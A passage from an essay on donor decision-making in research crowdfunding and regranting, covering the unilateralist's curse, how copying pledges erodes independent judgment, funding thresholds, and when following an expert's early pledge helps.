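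A little copying removes much of the protection. It raises the chance that a harmful project goes ahead from 20% to 63% when the project needs three pledges, and from 1.3% to 19% when it needs five. Donors who copy make it look as though several people have separately judged the project safe, when only one may have done so.

Many projects on Manifund lack even this protection, because one regrantor can pay the whole minimum. A founder with a harmful project can set a minimum of $5,000 and then needs only one person who believes in it.

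Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could act alone should share their evidence, hold a vote, or at least imagine how a vote would go. In their model, a majority vote does nearly as well as knowing the project's true value, but in practice it corrects people's biases only if they are partly independent.

If donors can't confer, each should demand stronger evidence than if she were the only possible funder. Suppose projects' true values vary around zero about as much as donors' errors in estimating them. With two possible funders, each should fund a project only if she estimates its value at 0.54 or more. With four, the threshold rises to about 1. A regrantor who likes a risky project should therefore be more cautious if several others could have funded it and chose not to.

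This advice can also stop good projects. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this admission against their argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons.

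How cautious donors should be depends on how common harmful projects are and how much harm they do. In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker's post, one person compared such giving to start-up investing, where one huge success can make up for 99 failures. Another objected that a start-up investor can lose only her money, whereas a donor could also cause harm by funding a combative, unconvincing spokesperson or a researcher who is careless with dangerous information.

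In reply, someone from the team behind Manifold imagined 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do almost nothing. Funding all of them does 600 units of good overall, and a cautious funder might miss the valuable one. But if two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding all of them does a net 1,000 units of harm.

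The Manifold team member thought the first case was closer to the truth, because the best projects do more good than the worst do harm and often don't look promising at first. Neither side gave data on how often projects do serious harm. A sensible compromise is to let one optimist fund a project if the worst likely outcome is wasted money, but to ask for several independent opinions if the project could do serious harm.

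### When it helps for experts to go first

Copying an expert can lead to better choices than judging alone. Suppose nine donors each have a 62% chance of telling a strong project from a weak one, as the researchers in *TASTE* may have had at first. If they judge independently, the majority will be right 77% of the time. An expert who is right 80% of the time does slightly better than the majority, so any one donor would gain by following her.

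They would do better still by combining their opinions with hers. If they gave her opinion about three times the weight of anyone else's, the group would be right 84% of the time. But if each of the nine spent five hours on the project, they would use 45 hours to raise their accuracy by four percentage points. That is probably too much work for a $10,000 project, though it would be well worth doing for a $1 million one.

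The saving depends on the expert pledging only when she is confident. If she also makes small pledges to projects she merely finds interesting, as regrantors sometimes do, donors who treat every pledge alike will overestimate many of those projects. She can prevent this by stating how sure she is and how long she spent on the decision.

Early pledges from friends can be informative too. Managers at Experiment.com told Sauermann and colleagues that a dishonest founder would be unlikely to ask friends and family to pay for a sham. Support from people who know the founder may therefore offer some protection against fraud, even if they can't judge the science.

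If funders always rely on the same expert and she undervalues one kind of research, they will all neglect it, though the problem won't be visible in any single decision. The Long-Term Future Fund's grantmaker made a similar point about funders who coordinate closely, and thought a network of independent funders might be more likely to notice unusual but excellent projects.

Donors can keep some of that independence without repeating all of the expert's work. For example, a donor who understood the mathematics behind Timaeus could have accepted Ryan Kidd's view of the team and assessed the theory herself.
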